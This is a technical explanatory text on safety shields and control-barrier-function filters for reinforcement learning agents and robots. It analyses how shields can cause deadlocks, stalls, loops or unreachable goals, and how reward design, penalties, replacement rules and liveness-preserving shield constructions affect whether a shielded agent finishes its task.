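If a deadlock occurs in operation, the robot still has to do something. Stopping is itself an action, so the shield would have allowed it if it had been checked and found safe. A robot on the ramp or a car at high speed can't stop safely. Stopping helps mainly when it is safe but was not among the actions the shield checked. For instance, the shield in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) chooses from a limited number of candidate actions, all of which may fail even though a safe action exists. The robot then tries a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance. If that fails, it backs up to the last state with an allowed action, then searches a larger set of candidates, and finally asks a human to take over. Every stop delays the robot's task, so the paper recommends reporting both the robot's collision rate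 and how often it uses these fallbacks.

The shield can also let the agent's own action through. The agent keeps moving, and its action may be harmless if the shield was too cautious, but the safety guarantee no longer holds. For shields that tolerate some risk, the software by Pranger and Könighofer instead allows only the lowest-risk actions when every action exceeds the limit. If the limit is 5% and the two available actions carry risks of 20% and 60%, the agent may take only the 20% action. On the ramp, where all risks are equal, this rule allows every action and so offers no protection.

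A backup controller can preserve the guarantee if the shield is designed around it from the start. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent's action goes through only if the safety controller can handle every state that might follow. Otherwise the controller acts instead. This restores the invariant, since the system always stays where the controller has a safe action. The agent loses some freedom, because it can't enter safe states that the controller can't handle. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a failsafe controller may be the only practical option when the shield has no time to compute all the safe actions. *RECREG* (2026) learns the backup policy during training. The shield then allows more actions as the backup improves, but it can be needlessly restrictive while the backup is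 poor.

Finally, the engineer can reject an unrealizable shield before deployment. This prevents the deadlock and any crash that might follow, but the robot can't be deployed until someone changes the rules, the robot or the assumptions. If the engineer makes the shield realizable by assuming weaker winds or fewer forklifts, the guarantee covers fewer situations.

For a shield that enforces absolute safety, a deadlock is a fault that engineers can remove with a longer lookahead, a more complete model or consistent rules. The robot's shield has no deadlocks because it allows at least one action everywhere in W. In the storeroom it always allows the robot to stay, so the robot isn't in a deadlock there, even though it will never deliver another parcel. In Kim and colleagues' navigation test, a shield that only prevented collisions likewise turned crashes into timeouts. Some robotics papers,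 however, do use "deadlock" for a robot that stands still although it could move on.

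## How can an agent that can always act safely still never finish?

A robot that has an allowed action at every step can still run forever without making a delivery. In the warehouse, this can happen in four ways: the robot stalls, moves in a loop, enters a trap, or has a shield that blocks it from reaching the goal.

In a stall, the robot stays in one place forever even though the shield would let it move on, for example by always waiting at A. In a loop, it keeps moving but never reaches its goal, for example by shuttling between A and B. The agent's policy is at fault in both cases, because a better policy would reach the goal under the same shield.

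A trap is a set of safe states from which the robot can no longer reach the goal. The storeroom T is a single-state trap, but a trap can also be a whole floor behind a one-way door, where the robot drives around freely. This looks like a loop, but no change of policy helps once the robot is inside. The agent's mistake was going in, but an agent that is still learning can't find out that the storeroom has no exit without trying it. In a simulator, this uses up one training episode and the engineer resets the robot, but in a real warehouse someone has to carry it out. The shield lets the robot in because the safety specification doesn't cover deliveries.

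A shield can also make the goal unreachable. Suppose the engineer doesn't know when forklifts use the crossing and models it as always occupied. In this model every attempt to cross ends in a crash, so the shield blocks them all. The robot can still wait at B or go back to A, so it isn't deadlocked. The shield is still safe and applies its rule correctly, but the error in the model makes deliveries impossible.

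A robot standing at B looks the same whether it has stalled or the shield is blocking its way. An engineer may not be able to tell which from the log of blocked actions, because a robot that has learned from many refusals may no longer try to cross. A more reliable test is to check on an accurate map of the building whether the robot can get from its current place to G, first with all actions and then with only those the shield allows.

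| Failure | Example | Can reach G with all actions? | Can reach G with allowed actions? | Usual fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | waits at A | yes | yes | agent |
| Loop | A, B, A, B, … | yes | yes | agent |
| Trap | stays in T | no | no | agent, for entering; specification, for permitting it |
| Goal closed off | can't cross from B | yes | no | model |

Sometimes the model is accurate but the rules make the goal unreachable. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) tested a shield on a simulated planner for medical evacuations. The planner was a fixed script that looked for the fastest facility and did not account for the rules about releasing patient records. Over 400 episodes without the shield, it completed every delivery but reached a forbidden state in 77% of episodes. With the shield, it never reached a forbidden state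 and completed 85% of deliveries. In all 60 failed episodes, the planner could not reach any facility that the rules permitted. Neither a better planner nor a more accurate model would have helped, so the operator would have to change the rules or accept the failures.

### When the shield's corrections undo progress

Stalls and loops can come from the shield as well as the agent. Replacing unsafe actions can cause them even if every replacement is safe and stays as close as possible to the action the agent chose.

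The standard example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares resources among clients. This one has two resources and grants each of them infinitely often. If a₁ and a₂ mean that it grants resource 1 and resource 2, it satisfies both GF a₁ and GF a₂. An engineer attaches a shield with a safety rule: in certain situations, the arbiter must answer a request by granting exactly one resource immediately. The arbiter has a fault and sometimes grants both. The following three steps then repeat for ever:

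| Step | Request? | Arbiter's output | Output after the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no grant of resource 1 | unchanged |
| 2 | yes | grants both resources | grants resource 2 only |
| 3 | no | grants nothing | unchanged |

In step 1 the shield would accept any output. In step 2 it has to withdraw one of the two grants. The safety rule allows either correction and both are equally small, but this shield always withdraws the grant of resource 1. In step 3 it passes the arbiter's output through again. The arbiter would grant both resources in every round without the shield, but the shielded system never grants resource 1. It therefore no longer satisfies GF a₁, even though the shield enforced its rule with minimal interference. Alternating between the two corrections would have preserved both liveness properties, and engineers can construct a shield that preserves them by including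 them in the game.

This happens only if the arbiter keeps making its mistake. If it made only finitely many mistakes, the shield would eventually stop intervening, and both grants would appear infinitely often.

A robot is more vulnerable because a correction changes where it is and therefore what it can do next. Suppose the robot's policy is good except that it once picks the ramp at A. The shield can replace this choice with waiting, going forward or entering the storeroom, because all three keep the robot in the winning region. If the shield picks the storeroom, the robot makes no more deliveries after that one correction.

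A shield can also trap an agent in a loop by the replacement action it chooses. Suppose a forklift is on the crossing at every odd-numbered step, and the robot always tries to cross as soon as it reaches B. It leaves A at step 0 and arrives at B at step 1, when a forklift is on the crossing. If the shield makes it wait, it crosses at step 2. If the shield sends it back to A, it returns to B at step 3 and meets the next forklift. This repeats forever, even though both replacements are safe and the agent proposes a sensible action whenever the way is clear.

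Some run-time enforcers only reject an action and leave the agent to find another. The evacuation planner still completed the delivery in 248 of the 308 episodes in which the shield rejected an action, because its script used the reason for each rejection to choose what to try next.

Language-model agents can find it much harder to recover from a blocked action. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran 2,970 simulated airline and retail service tasks with two small open models. They compared an agent acting alone with two designs in which a verifier checked each proposed action and returned rejected ones for revision. In one setting the verifier caught 94% of rule-breaking proposals, but after nearly 85% of interventions the agent failed to find a permitted alternative and looped or stalled until it ran out of turns. At most 5.3% of tasks in any setting succeeded without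 a violation. The verifier did not cause this low rate, since agents acting alone managed at most 2.6%. It changed the overall success rate, which includes rule-breaking successes, by less than four percentage points. It was not a shield in the strict sense, because it was a language model and let the last proposal through after three rejections. The effect of enforcement also depends heavily on the enforcer and the task. With one model on harmless retail tasks, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) measured completion rates of 53%, 37% and 10% under three different enforcers. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a case in which blocking actions raised task success, because those actions would have silently corrupted data the task needed.

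### Why a safety filter can stop a robot at an obstacle

Control engineers have studied this problem in detail for machines whose positions and commands vary continuously. Their usual shield is a safety filter, which changes the nominal policy's command as little as possible. The nominal policy is the agent's own way of choosing actions before the shield intervenes.

Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. If the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under the command u, the filter chooses the u closest to the nominal command that satisfies

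∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which h changes. The function α is increasing and zero at zero, so h may fall quickly far from the edge of the safe region, more slowly near the edge, and not at all on it. The system therefore never leaves the region.

For example, suppose a robot can move in any direction and its nominal policy steers it straight towards a goal, at a speed equal to the remaining distance. A round pillar with a radius of 1 metre stands in the way, its centre 3 metres from the goal. When the robot touches the pillar, the filter removes the part of its velocity that points into the pillar and leaves the part that runs along the edge. At the point on the pillar farthest from the goal, the whole velocity points into the pillar, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stands still.

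The robot is unlikely to get stuck on a round pillar. If it touches the pillar at an angle θ from the point farthest from the goal, measured from the pillar's centre, it keeps a sideways speed of 3 sin θ and moves further round. It gets stuck only if it approaches exactly in line with the centre and the goal, and any small disturbance frees it.

Now replace the pillar with an oval shelf, 2 metres deep and 6 metres long, with a long side facing the goal. The middle of the side away from the goal is closer to the goal than the points beside it. The filter keeps the robot from crashing into the shelf, but a robot that touches almost any point on that side slides to the middle and stops. The filter would allow it to drive round either end, but it would first have to move away from the goal, which its nominal policy never does.

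Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, call these points undesired equilibria. They consider nominal policies that would bring the system to its goal from any starting point if there were no filter. They prove that a point x* is an undesired equilibrium exactly when it lies on the edge of the safe region and

f̃(x*) = δ g(x*) G(x*)⁻¹ g(x*)ᵀ ∇h(x*) for some δ < 0.

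Here f̃ is the motion under the nominal policy, and G is the weighting the filter uses to measure the size of a correction. The equation means the nominal motion and the filter's push point in exactly opposite directions, so they can cancel. The points where they cancel stay the same if the engineer describes the obstacle with a different barrier function or changes α, but changing the nominal policy or the weighting can move or remove them.

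In the plane, a single bounded obstacle always produces an odd number k of undesired equilibria, provided each is either attracting or a saddle, which draws the system in from some directions and repels it in others. Of these, (k + 1)/2 are saddles and (k − 1)/2 are attracting. The pillar has one saddle. The shelf has an attracting point in the middle of its far side and a saddle near each end. Because k is odd, there is at least one undesired equilibrium, so some starting points always lead to a standstill. The best possible result is a single saddle, like the pillar's, but some obstacles rule this out. Mestres and colleagues describe a non-convex obstacle that has an attracting point under every nominal policy that would stabilise the system. In another example, every point on a line segment is an undesired equilibrium.

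Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar (2025) show in *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* that a system can also get stuck where the edges of several obstacles meet, because the obstacles' combined pushes balance the nominal motion. They also find that controllers can get stuck when they include progress towards the goal as a soft constraint, which they may relax when it conflicts with safety. This can happen on the edges of obstacles and even in the interior of the safe region.

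A filter can also cause a loop. In a three-dimensional example by Mestres and colleagues, the nominal policy makes the system spiral towards its goal, with a ball-shaped obstacle in the way. Along a circle on the ball's far side, the filter exactly cancels the motion towards the goal but leaves the rotation, so the system circles there forever. In two dimensions, engineers can rule out such loops by making α linear and steep enough. Every run that stays within a bounded area then ends at the goal or at an undesired equilibrium, so the system can still stall.

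However, runs don't always stay within a bounded area. Mestres and colleagues prove that for any linear system with fewer controls than state variables, there is a safe region where the system drifts away without limit from some starting points. No controller that keeps the system safe can bring it back from those points, so it never reaches its goal even though it never stops moving. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which a linear system with a flat safety boundary gets stuck, drifts away or reaches its goal from every starting point.

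Since the nominal policy and the filter cause these stalls together, an engineer can try adjusting both. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) train them jointly on simulated runs, with a penalty for staying far from the goal. In one obstacle-avoidance test, the initial design had an undesired equilibrium that attracted the system. Training removed it, while the filter kept the system safe. The method searches for a local optimum, so it may not succeed for every obstacle.

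### Agents that block each other

When several robots share a space, each is a moving obstacle for the others. Two robots that arrive at a doorway together may both stop to avoid a collision and then stay there, because nothing in either robot's filter makes one go first. Chandra, Zinage and colleagues (2023), in *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, attribute such standstills to symmetry. They compared twelve earlier methods for doorways, corridors and crossings. Seven of these avoid collisions, but five of the seven don't prevent standstills, and the other two prevent them only under certain conditions.

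In *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trace these standstills to equilibria on the edge of the safe region, as in the shelf example. Engineers often add a small random disturbance to break the symmetry, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee that the robots won't block each other again.

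Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but their filters can still hold them up. In tests of collision-avoidance systems, the Netherlands Aerospace Centre saw pairs of aircraft fly side by side for long periods, each repeatedly trying and failing to get past the other. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Deadlocks Is Not Enough*, reproduced this with a model of two aircraft that fly at the same constant speed and have filters that change only their headings. They distinguish three conditions:

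- Deadlock: an aircraft stays for ever at a point that is not its target. This is a stall in the terms used above.
- Livelock: an aircraft keeps moving for ever without reaching its target, which is a loop.
- Blocking mode: the filter is changing an aircraft's heading, and the direction from one aircraft to the other stays constant.

Minimal interference causes the blocking. If the direct heading to the target is unsafe, the filter selects the nearest safe heading. When the two aircraft are on roughly mirror-image courses, their corrections mirror each other too, so they end up flying in parallel. One could pass behind the other by making a larger turn, but its filter always selects the smaller one. Qi and colleagues saw the same behaviour with two other common avoidance methods.

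The blocking normally ends by itself, unlike a stall or a loop. As the aircraft fly on, the direction to each target changes until one aircraft's target is directly in line with the other aircraft. The first aircraft's nearest safe heading then switches to the other side, and it can go round the other aircraft. In a perfectly symmetric encounter, both aircraft may reach this point at the same time and keep reversing their headings, which produces a deadlock in the simulation. If both have the same target and prefer to turn the same way, they can circle it for ever.

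Blocking is more likely than deadlock, which requires an exact coincidence. Qi and colleagues considered an aircraft that meets another at a random position on a circle around it, flying in a random direction. They calculated a probability of 1/8 for blocking and zero for deadlock.

They also tested a remedy in 100 random encounters, with targets chosen from regions where blocking was likely. One aircraft temporarily aims at the other's current position, which makes its filter steer it round behind the other aircraft. Choosing which aircraft does this by a fixed rule cut the average flight time by 16.7% compared with not intervening, and choosing by estimated flight times cut it by 21.3%. The filters stayed active during the manoeuvre, and the aircraft kept a safe distance in every encounter.

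## Does the task reward make a shielded agent finish?

The robots that stalled at obstacles did so partly because their nominal policies did not account for the filter. A reinforcement learning agent that trains with its shield in place can adapt to it. The shield keeps the agent safe, and the reward gives it an incentive to make progress. With enough training, and under conditions set out below, the agent learns the highest-return policy that the shield permits. For some rewards, that policy is to wait forever, so the agent may not finish the task.

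### Why learning still converges

For many learning algorithms there is a proof that, with unlimited experience, the policy approaches the best one in any Markov decision process. A shield changes which actions reach the environment, so these proofs might no longer apply. Alshiekh and colleagues show that they do by treating the shield as part of the environment:

1. Pair each environment state s with each internal state q of the shield. The water-tank shield, for instance, has to remember how long ago the valve last switched.
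2. For a pre-shield, delete the blocked actions from each pair (s, q). For a post-shield, keep them, but give each one the consequences of its replacement.
3. The result is again a Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on such processes converges on this one.

The agent must be able to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's state, unless the environment's state already determines the shield's. A post-shield must also choose replacement actions by a rule that may be random, as long as its probabilities stay the same throughout training.

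*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best return under a perfect filter, the counterpart of the most permissive shield, equals the best return of any safe policy. A safe policy never triggers this filter, so it earns the same return with or without it. Any other policy becomes safe once the filter has corrected it. The result also assumes that training starts in the safe region, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time.

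The agent has to train with the same filter it will use when deployed. Oh and colleagues mention earlier studies in which policies unaware of their filter kept attempting unsafe actions and oscillated. An engineer may also be unable to build a perfect filter. *FAITH* (2026) contains a similar result for perfect filters, but its method learns the filter from data, so the result does not cover the deployed controller.

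The learned policy is optimal only among those the shield allows. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with a drone that delivers a package among buildings, where the wind has a 5% chance in each cell of pushing it off course. With a shield that allowed no risk, the drone took a long detour and its final reward was lower than with shields that tolerated a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps.

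All of these results concern the return. If waiting forever earns the highest return, an agent that learns perfectly will wait.

### What the experiments measured

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four kinds of task in 2017:

| Task | Main source of reward | Effect of the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in two grid worlds | visiting coloured regions in order | no violations, usually faster learning |
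| Car driving round a block | each step clockwise | no crashes, faster learning |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | game score | no violations, similar score |
| Water tank | low energy use | same quality of policy, reached sooner |

The shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took at most two seconds to compute. In the smaller, 9-by-9 grid world, a shielded agent reached the top score, but an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never did.

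These experiments show that a shield doesn't have to slow learning, but they are a weak test of whether the agent finishes its task. The car moved three pixels at every step, so it couldn't stall, and it earned a reward for each step in the right direction. The water tank task had no goal to reach.

In a recent comparison with a clearer goal, Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive to a fixed point among pillars, rewarding it for getting closer and adding a bonus on arrival. They ran each method five times. With a filter that simulated the consequences of each action, the car never broke a safety rule in training, and its final return matched an unfiltered agent's. In a second task, the car earned more for driving fast near a circle inside a walled square. The filtered agent learned this task much faster and ended with a higher return, probably because it lost no time to crashes.

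Pranger and Könighofer tested an agent that had to reach a goal while an adversary tried to catch it. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 per step. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one kept getting caught and its reward stayed low. In all these goal-reaching tasks, the reward made finishing better than waiting.

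### When waiting earns the most

In an otherwise unchanged version of the warehouse, the robot at B can no longer see whether a forklift is on the crossing, but the shield can. At each step the crossing is clear with probability 0.2, independently of earlier steps. The first delivery gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. Waiting gives no reward. If the robot tries to cross when a forklift is there, the shield makes it wait instead, and the engineer subtracts a penalty c from its reward.

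Let V be the value of trying to cross at every step. With probability 0.2 the robot earns 10, and with probability 0.8 it pays c and faces the same situation one step later. So

V = 0.2 · 10 + 0.8(−c + γV), which gives V = (2 − 0.8c)/(1 − 0.8γ).

The discount factor γ is below 1, so the denominator is positive and the sign of V depends only on c. Waiting forever has value 0, so it is better than trying once c exceeds 2.5, whatever γ is. Trying a few times and then giving up is also worse than waiting, because every attempt loses 0.8c − 2 on average.

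At γ = 0.9, trying is worth 7.1 without a penalty, 4.3 with a penalty of 1, and −1.4 with a penalty of 3. An engineer might well choose a penalty of 3, because it is less than a third of the reward for a delivery.

Learning still converges here. The robot can't see the forklifts, so it experiences crossing as an action that works one time in five. Its problem is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process in which the best policy is to wait. If the forklifts' movements depended on earlier steps, what the robot observes would no longer be a complete state, and the convergence argument might not apply. A robot that could see the forklifts would wait for a clear crossing and never incur the penalty, so crossing would be worth 7.1 to it for any c.

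More generally, if the crossing is clear with probability p and a delivery pays R, trying is worthwhile only if

c < pR/(1 − p).

The less often the crossing is clear, the smaller the penalty needed to stop the robot. If it were clear only 1% of the time, a penalty of about 0.1 would be enough.

Penalizing the robot for every step until it delivers makes waiting less attractive. At γ = 0.9, a step penalty of 0.5 raises the critical penalty from 2.5 to about 3.6. The engineer still has to know roughly how often the crossing is clear to set the two penalties correctly.

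A low discount factor can also make waiting the best policy, even if the shield never intervenes. The value of γ made no difference at the crossing because the costs and the reward of an attempt came in the same step. Now suppose the delivery point is 20 moves away, each move costs 1 in battery charge, and the last move earns 100. The value of making the trip is

100γ¹⁹ − (1 − γ²⁰)/(1 − γ).

This is 4.7 for γ = 0.9 and −3.5 for γ = 0.8. With the lower discount factor, the delivery is too far in the future to make the trip worthwhile.

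A high discount factor can keep the robot from finishing if it can earn rewards away from the goal. Suppose an engineer tries to guide the robot by giving it a reward of 1 each time it moves from A to B, and 10 for a delivery, which ends the task. Delivering straight away is worth 1 + 10γ. Shuttling between A and B forever earns 1 on every second step, which is worth 1/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9, delivering is worth more (10 versus 5.3), but at γ = 0.99, shuttling is worth more (50.3 versus 10.9). An agent that shuttles at γ = 0.99 has learned correctly, because shuttling earns more under this reward.

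The engineer can prevent this loop by subtracting 1 from the robot's reward each time it goes back to A. Oh and colleagues used a similar reward in their driving task. The car gains reward by approaching the goal and loses it by moving away, so it can't accumulate reward by going back and forth.

### How should the agent learn from a blocked action?

The penalty c is only one way to handle a blocked action in training. When a post-shield replaces an action, the engineer has to decide what to record for the agent to learn from. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options:

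- the proposed action, with the reward that the replacement earned;
- the proposed action, with that reward minus a penalty;
- the replacement, as if the agent had chosen it, which hides the blocked action from the agent;
- two records, one of the proposed action with a penalty and one of the replacement with its own reward.

For the robot that can't see the forklifts, the first three options have these effects at γ = 0.9:

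| Record of a blocked crossing | Value of always trying, judging by the records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "cross", reward 0 | 7.1 | keeps trying |
| "cross", penalty of 1 | 4.3 | keeps trying |
| "cross", penalty of 3 | −1.4 | waits forever |
| "wait", reward 0 | 10 | keeps trying, but expects too much |

In the last row, the engineer records only the actions that the robot carried out, so every recorded crossing happened when the way was clear and earned 10. The robot never learns that most attempts fail. If it also had a detour worth 8, it would keep trying to cross, although trying is really worth only 7.1.

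Even so, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the action the shield chose, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also advises learning from the executed action. This is sound if the agent can observe whatever the shield's decision depends on. A pre-shield avoids the difficulty, because the robot can tell from the list of allowed actions whether the crossing is clear. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state, and Krasowski and colleagues describe how to adapt it so that it considers only the allowed actions when it estimates the value of the next state. The robot then learns the correct value of 7.1.

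Experiments have given conflicting results on penalties. Krasowski and colleagues compared the options on a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. Adding a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Recording the replacement instead helped only when the shield chose the closest safe action, and it made performance worse when the shield chose a safe action at random. But the quadrotor's task was to hover at a fixed point, so the test can't show whether penalties discourage an agent from travelling to a goal.

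In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents playing a version of Snake learned better when they received −100 for every blocked action. But the same penalty would make waiting the best policy for the robot at the crossing unless the way was clear more than 91% of the time. Alshiekh and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in their larger grid world, where penalized agents settled on longer routes than necessary.

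Whether to use a penalty depends partly on whether the shield will stay. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, agents that got no feedback about unsafe actions did not learn to avoid them, which matters if the engineer plans to remove the shield. If the shield will stay, the agent can keep proposing unsafe actions without harm, and the reward for the replacement action is enough. Oh and colleagues use this option in their proof. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that guaranteeing safety requires keeping the shield, with or without a penalty.

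### Which action should replace it?

If the robot at A picks the ramp, a shield that chooses at random among the three safe actions sends it into the storeroom one time in three. A shield that always makes it wait avoids that trap, but the robot stays at A as long as it keeps picking the ramp.

Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list, and the shield carries out the first safe action on it, so the robot goes forward if it ranks that action second. An agent that lists three actions can also learn about up to four in a single step, because the shield substitutes another action if all three are unsafe. In the larger grid world, only an agent with a list of three and no penalties found the best route. The ranking doesn't help at the start of training, though, when the agent has no basis for preferring one action to another.

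A ranked list of actions also meets the condition for convergence. The whole list counts as the agent's action, so the shield's rule stays fixed even when the agent changes its ranking. A shield that instead picks whichever safe action the agent currently rates highest may not meet the condition. With such a shield, the same proposed action can have different consequences later in training, so the convergence argument doesn't directly apply.

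In the quadrotor test by Krasowski and colleagues, random replacement did better on average than choosing the closest safe action or showing the agent only safe actions. Random replacement makes the agent explore the safe actions evenly, whereas choosing the closest one leads it to explore the edge of the safe range too often. A fixed backup action with a penalty was also among the best methods. Again, hovering has no equivalent of the storeroom, so random replacement carried little risk of ending the task.

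The shield can also use planning to choose the replacement action. Pranger and Könighofer describe work by Banerjee and colleagues (2024), who replaced a fixed backup policy with a planner that accounts for both safety and progress on the task. Such a planner could send the robot forward from A even before the robot had learned to rank its actions, but it needs the goal's location, which the usual safety model leaves out.

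### When the agent rarely sees a reward

Even when the best policy under a reward is to finish the task, the agent may not learn it, because it has to reach the goal before it can learn that doing so is rewarded. Carr and colleagues studied this problem in six grid-based tasks where the agent sees only part of the state and most of the reward comes at the end. Their shields also keep the goal reachable.

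In two tasks, Evade and Obstacle, a shield helped the agent progress by keeping it alive long enough to find the reward. In Evade, the agent has to reach an escape door without being caught by a faster robot. An agent that moved at random reached the door in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. On average, it would first see a reward after about 100 episodes without the shield and 12 or 13 with it. In Obstacle, a maze with hidden traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the exit after about 47 steps with one.

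The shield can also slow the agent's progress. In Refuel, a rover with uncertain movements must cross a grid without running out of energy. The shield makes it turn back to recharge before it strays too far from a station, so it may need several attempts to reach the goal. When Carr and colleagues made the episodes very short, the shielded rover never arrived, while an unshielded one often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking running out of energy. With longer episodes, the shielded rover learned to reach the goal.

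An agent can learn to wait even when waiting is much worse than the best policy, as happened in Avoid. In this task, the agent has to cross a grid without being caught by patrolling robots. It gets 1,000 for reaching the goal, −1,000 if caught and −1 per step. Without a shield, it learned to stay in a corner that the patrols couldn't reach. This earned −100, the penalty for 100 steps, compared with 991 for the best policy. The penalty for waiting was too small to outweigh the danger of leaving the corner before the agent had learned to avoid the patrols.

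Carr and colleagues also tried rewarding agents according to their distance from the target. The agents learned faster at first, but their final performance was sometimes worse than with the original reward. Learning also depended on what the agent could observe. In Obstacle, a shielded agent that received the set of positions it might be in learned quickly, while one without this information took about 2,000 episodes. The shield relies on the same set, so this result is consistent with the advice to give the agent the information the shield uses.

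Carr and colleagues removed the shield after 1,000 of the 5,000 training episodes, either all at once or by gradually reducing the probability that it was active. The agents kept much of what they had learned. The table gives the number of episodes with a safety violation, averaged over the six tasks.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
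| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

When the shield was switched off gradually, the agents earned about as much as those that kept it. When it was switched off suddenly, they earned less, but still more than agents that never had a shield, because they had already found the reward. An engineer can therefore use a shield to get learning started and then remove it, but only where occasional violations are acceptable.

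### Rewards derived from temporal logic

A hand-written reward may accidentally encourage the robot to shuttle or wait. To avoid this, an engineer can derive the reward from a formula such as GF delivered. Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to do so. One uses a robustness measure, a number that expresses how strongly a run satisfies or violates the formula. The other translates the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks which parts of the task are complete, and uses it to generate the reward. For some of these algorithms, researchers have proved that the policy converges to one that satisfies the formula as well as possible.

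This guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited training, so the policy may still deliver nothing after a million episodes. If the automaton for F delivered gives a reward only on delivery, rewards are as sparse as in Evade, and the robot may train for a long time before it receives any.

A robot that delivers reliably in training may still fail later. Suppose two similar corridors lead to the delivery point. On each trip through one of them, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a door locks the robot in for good. The robot doesn't know which corridor this is, and the shield allows both because a locked door causes no crash. After 500 trips through each corridor, there is a 61% chance that the door has never locked, in which case the robot has no evidence to favour either corridor.

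The agent satisfies GF delivered if it settles on the safe corridor, but if it settles on the other corridor, it will eventually be locked in with probability one, so its probability of satisfying GF delivered is zero. More training would probably reveal that this door can lock. But a door that locks once in a million trips would have the same long-run effect and take far longer to discover, so no fixed amount of training is enough for every such building.

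The mistake matters much less for a limited task. If the robot has only 100 deliveries left, it has a 90% chance of completing them even through the wrong corridor. If an engineer knows that no event in the building is rarer than 1 in 1,000, they can calculate how many trips the robot needs to be very likely to find the faulty door locked at least once. Otherwise, the robot needs information that its training data don't contain. A model that lists every possible transition would include the locked door however rarely it occurs, and a shield using that model could keep the robot out of the corridor from the start.

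## Can a shield keep the goal reachable?

A shield that guarantees delivery has to set a deadline, so some designers aim only for a liveness-preserving shield, which must not prevent progress but does not force it. One kind ensures that if the agent satisfies its liveness properties without the shield, it also satisfies them with the shield. The other kind keeps the agent in states from which it can still achieve its goal, regardless of what it would have done without the shield.

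### Matching the unshielded agent

The comparison with the unshielded agent comes from hardware, where it prevents failures like that of the arbiter whose shield always withdrew the same grant. An engineer builds a shield that avoids these failures by solving a game in which the shield plays against both the circuit and its inputs, because it controls neither. To win, the shield must obey the safety rule at every step and meet two Streett conditions.

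A Streett condition consists of two sets of states, E and F, and requires

GF E → GF F.

The condition requires any play that visits E infinitely often to visit F infinitely often too. A play that visits E only finitely often satisfies the condition, no matter how often it visits F.

One of the two conditions makes the shield return control to the circuit. Without it, the shield could take over after the first error and never give control back. A single error can require several corrections in a row. For example, if the shield blocks an arbiter's signal to start a data transfer, the arbiter may keep counting the steps of a transfer that never began, and the arbiter and the shield stay out of step until the count finishes. For this condition, E contains every state, and F contains the states in which the shield has finished correcting. The play is always in E, so it has to visit F infinitely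 often.

The other condition compares outputs. The game contains two copies of a monitor for the arbiter's liveness properties, GF a₁ and GF a₂. One copy reads the circuit's own outputs, and the other reads the outputs after the shield's corrections. Each copy waits for a grant of resource 1, then for a grant of resource 2, and then starts a new round. It completes infinitely many rounds exactly when both grants appear infinitely often. The condition is therefore

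GF (the circuit completes a round) → GF (the shield completes a round).

The shield cannot determine in advance whether the circuit will keep completing rounds, but it only needs a strategy that makes the implication true in every run. For the arbiter, alternating between the two corrections is such a strategy.

Treating both goals as one round can leave one of them unprotected. If the arbiter stops granting resource 2, it completes no more rounds, and the shield may then withdraw every grant of resource 1. Using a separate Streett condition for each liveness property prevents this, but makes the game harder to solve.

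The comparison suits circuits because a circuit keeps running after a wrong output, so the game can track what it would have produced, but a robot may not keep running. If the warehouse robot's policy picks the ramp once, the unshielded robot would crash and never deliver again. It therefore doesn't satisfy GF delivered, so the comparison places no requirement on the shield, which may even replace the ramp with the storeroom.

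### Staying where the goal can still be won

The alternative design keeps the ordinary shield rule but computes the winning region for a stronger objective. For the robot, that objective is to deliver infinitely often without ever crashing.

With forklifts on the crossing, this objective is too strong. A forklift may stay there forever, so there is no state from which the robot can guarantee another delivery. The winning region is therefore empty, and a shield built on it would have to block every action.

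The engineer therefore needs an environment assumption, such as GF clear, which means that the crossing is clear infinitely often. Under this assumption, the robot can win from B by waiting until the crossing is clear. It can also win from A and G, because it can get to B from either. It can't win from the storeroom T, however often the crossing clears.

| Objective | Assumption | Winning region |
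|---|---|---|
| never crash | none | A, B, G, T |
| never crash, keep delivering | none | empty |
| never crash, keep delivering | crossing clear infinitely often | A, B, G |

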